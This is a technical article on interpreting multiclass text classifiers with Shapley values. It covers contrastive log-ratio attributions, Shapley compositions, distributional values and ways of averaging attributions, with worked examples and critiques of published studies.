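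Zero-shot classifiers often have a multi-label setting too, which the reply about cheese recommends. According to *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, submitting labels one at a time with this setting gives the same scores as submitting them together, so a label's attributions no longer depend on the other labels. However, many labels can score above 0.9. The thread recommends making the labels compete where possible, because picking the best of several is easier than judging each one separately.

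*Shapley Chains* (2023) argues that explaining several outputs separately assumes they are independent, which is often untrue. Linearity does not require independence, and the attributions for each label are correct even if the labels are related. The concern is more relevant to classifier chains, which use the prediction for one label as an input for the next. If a chain predicts sadness before anger, "humiliated" might affect anger only through the predicted sadness, and an explanation of anger alone would not show this route.

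### Plots that combine or omit classes

Many users want a single number for each token instead of six attributions. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) sums the absolute values of a feature's attributions over all classes to find the features with the greatest overall impact. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* advises against this because the total doesn't show which classes the feature favours.

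The totals can also rank words misleadingly, as the emotion example shows:

| Token | Attribution for sadness | Total over six classes, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| "humiliated" | +0.855 | 1.710 |
| "feel" | −0.004 | 0.356 |
| "didn" | +0.009 | 0.082 |

By this total, "feel" is more than four times as important as "didn". But "feel" mainly shifts probability from anger to joy, and both classes end up with probabilities close to zero. "Didn" has a larger attribution than "feel" for sadness, the predicted class. The total for "humiliated" is twice its attribution for sadness, because its losses in the other five classes equal its gain for sadness. In log-odds, its total is 32, and adding other unlikely emotions to the classifier would probably raise it.

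Plots that show only the predicted class avoid this double counting, but they don't show which classes the probability came from. The +0.855 for "humiliated" would look the same if all of it had come from joy or all of it from anger.

Software defaults can cause a more serious error. Hugging Face's text classification software returns only the most probable label unless the user asks for more, and the code in the error report records scores only for the labels it receives. For the fully masked emotion text, the code would receive 0.279 for anger and nothing for sadness, although the base value for sadness should be 0.132. Users therefore need to request scores for all classes, even if they plan to show only one.

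## Comparing classes with differences and log-ratios

Since a word's attribution for one class also depends on the other classes, it helps to ask about two classes together, as in "Why anger rather than joy?". Kumar and colleagues cite a review by Tim Miller, who found that people normally explain an event relative to one that did not happen.

The user first has to choose which two classes to compare. For a misclassified text, the natural pair is the predicted class and the correct one. For other texts, it is usually the two most probable classes. Some evidence for using the runner-up comes from image classification. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, changing pixels to widen the gap between the raw scores of the target class and the runner-up increased the target's probability and the accuracy, while changing pixels according to the target's raw score alone mainly increased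 that score.

### Subtracting one class from another

Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the outputs for classes $a$ and $b$. Because Shapley values are linear, the attribution of token $i$ for the difference is the difference between its two attributions:

$$\phi_i(f_a - f_b) = \phi_i(f_a) - \phi_i(f_b)$$

*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) was an early proposal to build such comparisons from SHAP values. Chen and Guo state this identity for class probabilities. In the emotion example, "humiliated" had SHAP values of −0.199 for anger and −0.395 for joy, so its value for anger minus joy is +0.196.

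A difference in probability still depends on the remaining classes, but a log-ratio does not. The softmax denominator $D = \sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the same for both classes and cancels:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (z_a - \log D) - (z_b - \log D) = z_a - z_b$$

Any function $g$ added to every raw score also cancels, so the attributions no longer depend on which of many equivalent sets of raw scores the classifier uses.

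Adding a third label also doesn't change the log-ratio between the first two, provided that their raw scores stay the same. In the example about cheese, adding "food" cut the probability of "art" from 0.64 to 0.01, but "art" remained 1.8 times as probable as "war". The attributions for the log-ratio sum to +0.58 with or without "food". The attributions for the difference in probability sum to +0.28 without it and only +0.005 with it.

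For a multinomial logistic regression on word presence with an empty baseline, the log-ratio attribution of a word in the text is exactly $\beta_a - \beta_b$, the difference between the word's coefficients for classes $a$ and $b$. In all three equivalent sets of coefficients for the invented emotion word, anger's coefficient is 1 higher than joy's.

### Technology or finance?

Chen and Guo explain how BART-large-MNLI, a zero-shot classifier, assigns the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" to one of six business sectors. The sentence describes Upstart, a financial technology company. They delete "AI", "lending" or both and record the probabilities of the technology and finance sectors.

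| Words present | Technology | Finance | Technology − finance | log(technology/finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 3.31 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 | −0.77 | −2.80 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Attribution of "AI" | +0.55 | −0.31 | +0.86 | +3.11 |
| Attribution of "lending" | −0.22 | +0.48 | −0.70 | −2.99 |

For the technology class, "AI" contributes 0.82 − 0.24 = 0.58 when it is added first and 0.56 − 0.05 = 0.51 when it is added second, which averages to 0.55. The other single-class attributions are calculated the same way.

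The last two columns are calculated from the eight probabilities in Chen and Guo's paper, which does not include these columns. "AI" raises the log-ratio by 3.31 − 0.41 = 2.90 when it is added first and by 0.53 + 2.80 = 3.33 when it is added second, an average of 3.11. "Lending" contributes −3.20 when added first and −2.78 when added second, an average of −2.99.

The two contributions of "AI" are close, so its attribution is nearly a regression coefficient for this comparison. The word multiplies the ratio of technology to finance by 18 without "lending" and by 28 with it. Its effect on the probability of finance varies much more, from −0.13 to −0.49.

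"Lending" and "AI" are almost equally strong on the log-ratio, which also casts doubt on Chen and Guo's suggestion that "lending" counts only weakly against technology (−0.22, compared with +0.55 for "AI") because lending often involves advanced technology. Part of the difference in size between the two SHAP values comes from the probability scale. Technology starts at 0.24, so when added first, "lending" can lower it by at most 0.24, while "AI" can raise it by up to 0.76.

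The comparison does not show the effect on the other four sectors. The log-ratio attributions almost cancel, with a total of +0.12, yet the combined probability of technology and finance rises from 0.40 to 0.89. A second log-ratio, of these two sectors together against the other four, captures this rise, with attributions of +1.16 for "AI" and +1.33 for "lending". Both words make the company look more like a technology or finance company, but they have opposite effects on which of the two it looks like.

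The log-ratio attribution is the difference between two classes' attributions for raw class scores or for log-probabilities. Subtracting SHAP's log-odds attributions gives a different result, because log-odds compare each class with all the others. For "AI", the log-odds attributions are +2.93 for technology and −2.02 for finance, a difference of 4.95 instead of 3.11. If the attributions are estimates, both classes should use the same sampled coalitions.

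In Chen and Guo's other sector example, the classifier mislabels a description of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund, giving it a probability of 0.64 for technology and 0.14 for finance. Subtracting the published finance attributions from the technology ones gives +0.70 for "artificial intelligence and machine learning", −0.20 for "quantitative investment management" and −0.04 for "trading strategies". Chen and Guo conclude that the two financial phrases contribute very little. This seems right for "trading strategies", but the difference for "quantitative investment management" is more than a quarter the size of the difference for the AI phrase. Calculating the log-ratio attributions would require the classifier's outputs for the partly replaced texts, which the paper does not give.

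### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues analyse all the classes together using the Aitchison geometry, which statisticians developed for data where only the proportions matter, such as the chemical make-up of rocks. In this geometry, adding two distributions means multiplying their probabilities class by class and rescaling them to sum to one. The uniform distribution acts as zero because adding it changes nothing.

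A token's Shapley composition is its average contribution under these rules:

1. For each order of arrival, divide the class probabilities after the token arrives by those before it.
2. Take the geometric mean of these ratios over all orders, separately for each class.
3. Rescale the results to sum to one.

The table applies this to the sector example, treating the other four sectors as one class.

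| | Technology | Finance | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither word | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Composition of "AI" | 0.894 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| Composition of "lending" | 0.046 | 0.906 | 0.048 |
| Probability with both words | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the first three numbers in each column gives 0.0098, 0.0058 and 0.0019, and rescaling these gives the last row. Only the ratios within a row are meaningful, so the 0.894 is not the probability of technology for any text. The ratios give every pairwise comparison between classes. For "AI", log(0.894/0.040) is 3.11, the same log-ratio attribution as before.

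Noé and colleagues present a theorem that Shapley compositions are the only attributions that satisfy linearity, symmetry and efficiency in this geometry. Uniqueness also requires the dummy property, because dividing the total change equally among all tokens would satisfy the other three.

A composition can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension fewer than the number of classes. With three classes this is a flat plane, and the directions that favour each class are 120° apart. The tokens' arrows, laid end to end, lead from the base distribution to the classifier's output. An arrow's length shows how strongly the token changes the distribution, and its angle to a class direction shows whether it favours that class:

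- Below 90°, the class gains relative to the geometric mean of all the classes.
- At 90°, it neither gains nor loses on that measure.
- Above 90°, it loses.

In the sector example, the arrow for "AI" has length 2.36 and lies 9° from the technology direction and 129° from the finance direction. The arrow for "lending" has length 2.42 and lies 1° from the finance direction. In one of Noé and colleagues' examples, a classifier of iris flowers, the arrow for petal length is almost at right angles to the direction for the species *virginica*. Petal length helps the classifier choose between the other two species.

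Angles still depend on the list of classes. The invented emotion word that raised sadness by 8 and anger by 1 lies 94° from anger, so it counts slightly against anger. Adding four more emotions whose scores the word leaves unchanged would lower the average change and reduce the angle to 89°, so the word would count slightly in favour of anger. The log-ratio of anger to joy would stay at +1.

With more than four classes, a single plot cannot show the whole space. Noé and colleagues then compare groups of classes, using the log-ratio of the groups' geometric means. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) instead subtracts the sum of a group's scores from the score of one class. With raw class scores, this loses a main advantage of comparing classes, because adding $g$ to every score no longer cancels out. If the group has four members, the result changes by $-3g$. Subtracting the group's average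 instead of its sum makes the shift cancel.

Noé and colleagues demonstrate their method on flowers and handwritten digits, not on text. Their estimation algorithm assumes independent features and needs more computation as the number of features grows, so long texts would require a lot of computation.

### Where the probability comes from

The attribution for technology minus finance can be positive even if no probability moved from finance to technology. For example, technology might have gained from healthcare while finance lost to energy. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) try to measure movements of probability between classes directly in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*.

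Distributional values treat the classifier's output as a random draw of one class. Adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each raw class score and picking the highest total selects each class with exactly its softmax probability. The method makes this draw with and without a token, using the same noise both times, and records any switch from one class to another. A token's distributional value gives the probability of each switch, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights.

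For the invented emotion word, the probability of a switch from anger to sadness is about 0.28, and from joy to sadness about 0.22. The total probability of switches into a class minus the total probability of switches out of it equals the token's ordinary Shapley value for that class. Distributional values can also show effects that cancel out. If a token switches a prediction on when it is added first and off when it is added second, its Shapley value is 0, but its probability of changing the prediction is 1.

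Franceschi and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model, using sentences such as "She works as a" and "He works as a". They limited the next word to about 100 options. Changing the subject from male to female altered the predicted word with probability 0.80, and the most likely switch was from "pilot" to "nurse", at 0.29. In a larger version of GPT-2, the probability of any change was 0.46.

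They write that how the randomness is generated does not affect the results, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose classes A, B and C each have probability 1/3, and a token changes these to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. One valid way to draw a class is to divide the range from 0 to 1 among the classes and pick a random point. If the classes are ordered A, B, C along the range, the token switches B to A and C to B, each with probability 1/3. If the order is A, C, B, the token only switches C to A, with probability 1/3. Class probabilities alone do not determine which classes the probability moved between, so anyone reporting distributional values should state how the randomness was generated.

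### Tests on language models and text classifiers

Comparing classes matters most when there are many possible outputs. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* treats GPT-2's 100 most probable next words as 100 classes. For a sentence about scientists who find unicorns "living in a", the top word is "cave". The final "a" gets +4.80 in log-odds and "in" gets +2.87, while the two pieces of "unicorns" together get only +1.20. An article makes almost any singular noun more likely, so we can learn little from these numbers about why the model ranks "cave" above "forest".

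*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) explains why a model predicts one next word rather than another. For "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours it over "walking". One of the paper's methods measures how deleting an input word changes the model's output for each of the two candidate words, then subtracts one change from the other.

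Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without explanations, 63.1% when shown deletion effects for one word, and 64.6% when shown the difference in effects between the two words. With a gradient-based method, the same switch from one word to the difference raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6%. Yin and Neubig report these gains as statistically significant, but the gains are small.

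Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, compared pairs of classes to find bias in a classifier of 27 professions. They masked the names and pronouns in short biographies and measured the change in $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$, the first class's share of the two classes' probability. When the classifier predicted "paralegal", masking lowered this share by an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". In the dataset, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The classifier seems to use gender mainly to separate these two similar professions, which an explanation of "paralegal" alone would not show.

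Later results are more mixed. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared explanations of one class's raw score with explanations of the difference between two. For RoBERTa classifiers of five medical professions, the two ranked words similarly, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. For T5, a model that generates its label as text, the correlations were only 0.38 to 0.62. RoBERTa's two kinds of explanation differed more from each other when the top two classes had similar probabilities.

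Eberle and colleagues also asked people to highlight the words that justified a label. People chose about four words when the question named an alternative profession and eight when it did not. But explanations that compared two classes matched the highlighted words no better than ordinary explanations did. The study used at most eight classes, and Eberle and colleagues note that results could differ with hundreds of closely related labels.

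Finding a suitable alternative may be the largest practical difficulty. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) studied 926 failures of small language models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and computer tasks. A usable pair consisted of the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path, with the wrong token's raw score at least 1 higher than the replacement's. Depending on the test, only 17% to 41% of failures had such a pair.

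Comparing a pair, where one existed, was often informative. One model used a comma despite an instruction not to. The attributions for the comma against "and" showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence, while in a larger model it clearly counted against the comma. Many errors on the mathematics test remained unexplained. These text studies used deletion, gradients or related methods, so they are stronger evidence for comparing classes in general than for Shapley values.

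### Many classes, tiny probabilities and interactions

Six classes form 15 pairs, 27 professions form 351, and SHAP's 100 next words form 4,950. One set of log-probability attributions is enough to calculate every comparison by subtraction. But nobody can read thousands of comparisons, and a user who looks through enough of them will probably find one that supports an explanation they already favour. Choosing the pair before seeing the attributions reduces this risk.

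Like log-odds, log-ratios can give great weight to tiny probabilities. If the other class's probability stays the same, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes the log-ratio as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. This also makes log-ratios sensitive to rounding. SHAP's emotion example gives anger a final probability of 0.001, which could have been rounded from anything between 0.0005 and 0.0015. The log-ratio of sadness to anger is then somewhere between 6.5 and 7.6, so users should calculate it from unrounded outputs.

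Jacovi and colleagues' two-class share always stays between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of tiny probabilities. It equals the sigmoid of the log-ratio, so other classes still cancel out. In the sector example, its Shapley values are +0.47 for "AI" and −0.44 for "lending". However, the sigmoid brings back interactions.

A log-ratio also keeps interactions that arise inside the classifier, such as the one between "not" and "good", so its attributions can still have the opposite sign from the deletion effects.

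## Averaging attributions over many texts

People who say that a word generally raises a classifier's output have usually averaged its attributions over many texts. The average gives one number per word for a whole corpus, so it looks even more like a regression coefficient than a single attribution does. But researchers summarize attributions in several ways, which can rank the same words differently.

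### Five summaries of the same attributions

As an invented example, suppose a classifier has scored 1,000 film reviews. "Masterpiece" occurs in 10 reviews and has an attribution of +1.5 each time. "Also" occurs in 500 and gets +0.1 each time. "But" occurs in 400 and gets +0.5 in half of them and −0.5 in the other half. No word occurs twice in a review, and a word gets 0 in reviews that lack it.

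| Summary | "masterpiece" | "also" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean when the word occurs | +1.5 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Mean over all texts | +0.015 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Total | +15 | +50 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value over all texts | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Largest absolute value | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Only a word's mean attribution over the texts that contain it is on the scale of a regression coefficient. The mean over all texts multiplies this value by the share of texts containing the word, and the total multiplies it by the number of those texts, so "also", which is more common, ranks above "masterpiece" on both. The mean absolute value ranks "but" first because it ignores the sign of each attribution.

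In a linear model of word presence, the difference between an averaged attribution and a coefficient can be calculated exactly. If the baseline is the corpus average, a word's mean attribution over that corpus is always zero, because the positive and negative differences from the average cancel. The mean absolute value is $2|\beta|p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of texts with the word. In the earlier example, "masterpiece" had a coefficient of +1.5 and occurred in 2% of reviews, while "bad" had −1.2 and occurred in 25%. Their mean absolute values are 0.06 and 0.45, so "masterpiece" looks about an eighth as important as "bad" despite its larger coefficient.

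SHAP's documentation adds up absolute attributions over ten film reviews and notes that "a" ranks high partly because it is so common. It then shows the largest absolute value instead. *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models* (2025) also ranks words by their largest absolute value, and states that a word's SHAP value does not depend on how often it occurs. That is true within one text, but across many texts a common word has more chances to reach an extreme value. If a word's attributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest absolute value is typically about 0.18 in 10 texts and 0.34 in 1,000. This may partly explain why "La" ("the") is among the study's top words, along with "conservación" and "restauración".

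Some researchers filter the words first. *An Interpretable Soft-Sensor Framework for Dissertation Peer Review Using BERT* (2025) removes stop words and all words except nouns, then combines each remaining word's frequency with its total SHAP value. This filter suits the paper's aim of finding the topics that reviewers evaluate, but it removes "not" and every adjective of praise or blame.

The choice of summary can determine a study's conclusion. *SiBot* (2026), a study of AI-generated text, ranks terms by mean absolute SHAP value over all classes. "Things", "people" and "frequently" rank near the top, and the study calls the lack of topic words "direct evidence" that its classifier relies on style. But this summary favours common words. A classifier could rely heavily on hundreds of topic words that each occur in too few texts to rank high. Testing the classifier on topics absent from its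 training data would be more informative.

### What the mean mixes together

Even when a word's attributions are averaged only over its occurrences, the mean depends on the corpus as well as the classifier. In the log-odds plots of the two film reviews in SHAP's sentiment notebook, the word "but" appears on its own three times, with attributions of +0.76, −1.74 and +0.10. Their mean is −0.29, which is not close to any of them.

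A word's mean attribution depends on the mix of contexts because the classifier responds to words jointly. In the earlier invented example, "good" had an attribution of 2 by itself and 0.5 in "not good". With the same classifier, its mean attribution is 1.7 if "good" is negated in 20% of the texts that contain it, and 1.25 if it is negated in half of them.

When correlated words are redundant, each word's mean attribution also depends on how often they appear together. Suppose a classifier lowers the score by 2 if a review contains "waste", "time" or both. "Waste" gets −2 in reviews without "time" and −1 in reviews with it.

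Text length affects attributions most on the probability scale. In an earlier example, two equally strong words in a short text had attributions of 0.24 each, while ten such words had 0.05 each. A word typical of short texts can therefore have a higher mean attribution than an equally strong word typical of long ones. Differences in base values between texts add further variation.

Selecting texts by their predicted class can by itself create a pattern in the mean attributions. Suppose the classifier rates as positive 150 of the 200 reviews in which "but" has an attribution of +0.5, and only 50 of the 200 in which it has −0.5. The mean for "but" is then +0.25 among reviews rated positive and −0.25 among those rated negative. An analyst looking only at positive predictions would conclude that "but" is favourable, although its mean over all 400 reviews containing the word is zero.

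A regression coefficient avoids much of this by holding the other words fixed. With an interaction term, a regression fitted to the scores for "not good" would give "good" an effect of +2 without "not" and −1 with it, no matter how common negation was. Without the interaction term, the coefficient for "good" would also depend on the mix of texts.

An average marginal effect also depends on the mix, but it describes changes to complete texts. With 20% negation, deleting "good" lowers the score by 1.4 on average, while the mean attribution is 1.7. With 50% negation, the average drop is 0.5 and the mean attribution is 1.25.

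### Student talk

Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, classified what students say while solving problems in groups. One BERT model sorted utterances into neutral, negative and positive emotional states. For each class, they averaged each word's SHAP values over the test utterances and listed the 20 words with the largest averages, ignoring sign.

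"Huh" has an average attribution of +0.78 for the negative state and −0.77 for the neutral one. These values nearly cancel because a word's attributions sum to zero across the three classes and the positive class is rarely likely (only 8 of the 306 test utterances were positive). Wong and colleagues suggest that the model treats neutral as the opposite of the two emotional states, but the values would nearly cancel even if it did not.

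The zero sum also lets us calculate an average that the lists leave out. "Congratulations" averages +0.07 for the positive state, which Wong and colleagues consider a sensible association, and −0.19 for neutral, so its average for the negative state must be about +0.12. On average, the word moved the model further towards "negative" than towards "positive".

A second model classified the purpose of each utterance. For the class "regulating scripting", where students organize how the group follows its instructions, most of the top 20 words count against the class. Wong and colleagues conclude that a model can classify well without a reasonable explanation. But there may be an explanation that the ranking leaves out. A few words such as "hypothesis" strongly indicate another class, while the evidence for this one may be spread over many words that are each too weak to reach the top 20.

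The ranking was more useful for finding a suspicious word. "Alcohol" counted towards several problem-solving classes, and the transcripts showed that this was because the task concerned the width of a road and students had talked about drink-driving. Here the average was a reason to read the texts, and it can be much less accurate for that purpose than for estimating an effect.

### Recommendation letters

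In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical residency programme. They replaced names with placeholders and male terms such as "he" with female ones, then trained three language models to predict the applicant's gender from the edited letters. They ranked words that occurred at least 20 times by mean SHAP value. "Humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" pointed to women, while "military", "combat" and "humble" pointed to men.

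They then tested the ranking by masking the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retraining the models. The table shows the macro F1 score, which averages an accuracy measure called F1 over the two genders.

| Training texts | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender terms replaced | 0.577 | 0.553 | 0.561 |
| Top SHAP words also masked | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.408 |
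| Top TF-IDF words masked instead | 0.563 | 0.530 | 0.407 |

Alexander and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on these words, but the results for DistilBERT and RoBERTa weakly support this. The falls in score are small, and with about 900 test letters, accuracy alone has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. For RoBERTa, masking words chosen by TF-IDF, which involves no classifier, lowered the score more than masking the SHAP words did.

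Llama 2's much larger fall is misleading. After masking, the retrained model had an accuracy of 69% and an average recall of exactly 50%. A model would get the same scores by answering "male" for every letter, since 69% of the letters are for men. The retrained model had stopped distinguishing between the letters, but we can't tell from the scores whether the masked words were essential or the training failed.

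Alexander and colleagues also masked single words without retraining and counted how often DistilBERT's prediction flipped. Masking "impressed" changed the prediction from female to male 14 times and from male to female about 9 times. A single mean would hide this difference between letters. However, the counts come only from letters that the first model classified correctly and the retrained one did not.

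### Risk factors in annual reports

Chen and Guo's experiment with annual reports averages attributions over repeated runs instead of over texts. Each attribution belongs to one heading in the risk section of Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies must file. For each company, GPT-5.2 scored every combination of headings 30 times on a scale from 0 to 10.

To compare two banks, they sorted the risks of both under the same six headings:

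| Risk heading | Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | Wells Fargo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.10 | 3.18 |
| Market, interest rate and liquidity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Operational and technology | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| Regulatory and legal | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| Strategic and external | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Other | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Chen and Guo consider these results consistent with what happened to the banks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates and a run on its deposits, and Wells Fargo was under regulatory restrictions after a scandal over fake accounts.

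Both banks got a total score of 10.0, though only one collapsed. This is probably because the prompt required GPT-5.2 to give the empty combination 0 and use the full scale, so the complete disclosure of almost any company would end up near 10. The attributions are then closer to shares of each bank's total than to amounts of risk, so Wells Fargo's higher regulatory attribution (2.04 against 1.10) does not establish that it had more regulatory risk. GPT-5.2 had also probably learned of the collapse in training.

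The prompt affected single headings too. Chen and Guo credit GPT-5.2 with recognizing that Silicon Valley Bank's "General Risk Factors" were too generic to matter much, but the prompt included an instruction to score generic statements 0. It also included the full disclosure each time GPT-5.2 scored a combination of headings, so the "absent" headings were still in its input.

For the third company, the shoe maker Crocs, the baseline was the previous year's report, and the attributions explain a change in risk of +5.33. Financial and accounting risks account for +2.80, after Crocs took on debt to buy another brand. Economic risks account for −0.70, as the pandemic eased. This is the experiment's most regression-like result because the comparison is specific and both signs are easy to interpret.

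### What a confidence interval covers

Chen and Guo give 95% confidence intervals, such as 3.92 to 4.15 for credit risk under Silicon Valley Bank's own headings. These account only for variation between GPT-5.2's answers to one prompt about one report. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how the results would change for other banks or a differently worded prompt.

Suppose "good" has a mean attribution of 0.4 in 100 randomly chosen reviews, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean over all reviews of the same kind is about 0.2 to 0.6, given this classifier, baseline and output scale. The interval does not account for changes from retraining the classifier or moving to another kind of text. Although the whole interval is above zero, about a third of the individual attributions are negative if they are normally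 distributed. The interval is too narrow if many of the reviews come from the same few writers, or if the analyst picked "good" because it topped the ranking.

Taking the mean absolute value also prevents errors in the individual attributions from cancelling, because each one counts as positive. If a word has no effect and its estimated attributions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean absolute value is about 0.08, however many texts the analyst adds.

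Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that no method existed for confidence intervals on the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value. They aim to estimate these averages for the true relationship between inputs and outcome, which a fitted classifier only approximates. Using the fitted classifier in place of that relationship biases the average, and the bias is negligible only if the classifier's error shrinks faster than flexible models can achieve. They add correction terms that remove the main part of the bias, and they smooth the sharp corner of the absolute value at zero.

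Their theory requires that any mixture of two inputs could itself occur. Texts can easily violate this. If "Francisco" never appears without "San", the data contain no information about the outcome for "Francisco" alone.

### Shapley regressions

Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, brings regression back in a different way. The method trains a model on one part of the data, computes Shapley values on another part, and regresses the actual outcomes on them:

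$$y_i = \phi_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for text $i$, such as the reviewer's rating, and $\phi_k(x_i)$ is the attribution of feature $k$ in that text. The coefficient $\beta_k$ should be close to 1 if the model has learned the feature's contribution correctly, and close to 0 if the contribution is noise. The test checks whether the data rule out a coefficient of zero or less.

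The Shapley regression coefficient shows how closely the model's attributions for a word match the word's association with the outcome, not the word's effect. The attributions already contain the sign and size, so a strongly negative word and a weakly positive one both get a coefficient of 1 if the model has learned them well. For example, suppose a linear model of word presence gives "good" a coefficient of 1.0, but a regression on new reviews gives it 0.8. The Shapley regression coefficient is then 0.8/1.0 = 0.8, which means the model has exaggerated the word's association with the rating by a quarter.

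Joseph therefore reports a second number, the feature's average share of the total absolute attribution, with stars for statistical significance. The sign of this number comes from an ordinary linear regression and can still mislead for a word like "but", whose direction depends on context.

The test also requires the model's error to fall quickly enough relative to the size of the test sample. If the error falls with the cube root of the number of training texts, 20,000 training texts allow a test sample of only about 740. Joseph avoids this limit by rotating the roles of the samples and taking the median result, but then has to treat a 95% interval as a 90% one. Joseph says a main drawback is having to calculate Shapley values for many features, and a text classifier has thousands of words, most of them rare. The method is more practical for a few groups of words, such as praise, complaints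 and negations.

### The model, the data and the world

A mean attribution can lead readers to three different claims, which need different evidence. The word "humanitarian" in the recommendation letters shows the difference.

| Claim about | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The classifier is more likely to answer "female" when a letter contains "humanitarian" | Delete or replace the word and run the classifier again |
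| The data | Letters for women contain "humanitarian" more often than otherwise similar letters for men | Counts, or a regression of the true labels on the words |
| The world | Using the word changes an applicant's chances | An experiment in which reviewers see different versions of a letter |

SHAP values are calculated from the classifier's outputs, so they are direct evidence only about the first claim. Accurate predictions on new data give some support to the second claim, but the classifier may use one of two correlated words and ignore the other. A Shapley regression helps here because it compares the attributions with the true labels. Retraining after masking, as Alexander and colleagues did, also tells us more about the data than about the original model, since the new model can learn to use other words instead.

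Neither the attributions nor the labels can establish the third claim. The applicant's gender may influence which words a writer chooses, but those words have no real effect on the label, which is the applicant's gender. The effect that matters is on the people who read the letters. Alexander and colleagues had no data on which applicants the programme accepted, and they state that their work cannot link gendered language to those decisions.

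The same gap exists in the 10-K study. If Silicon Valley Bank had left the credit section out of its report, GPT-5.2 would probably have given it a lower risk score, but the bank would still have held the same loans.
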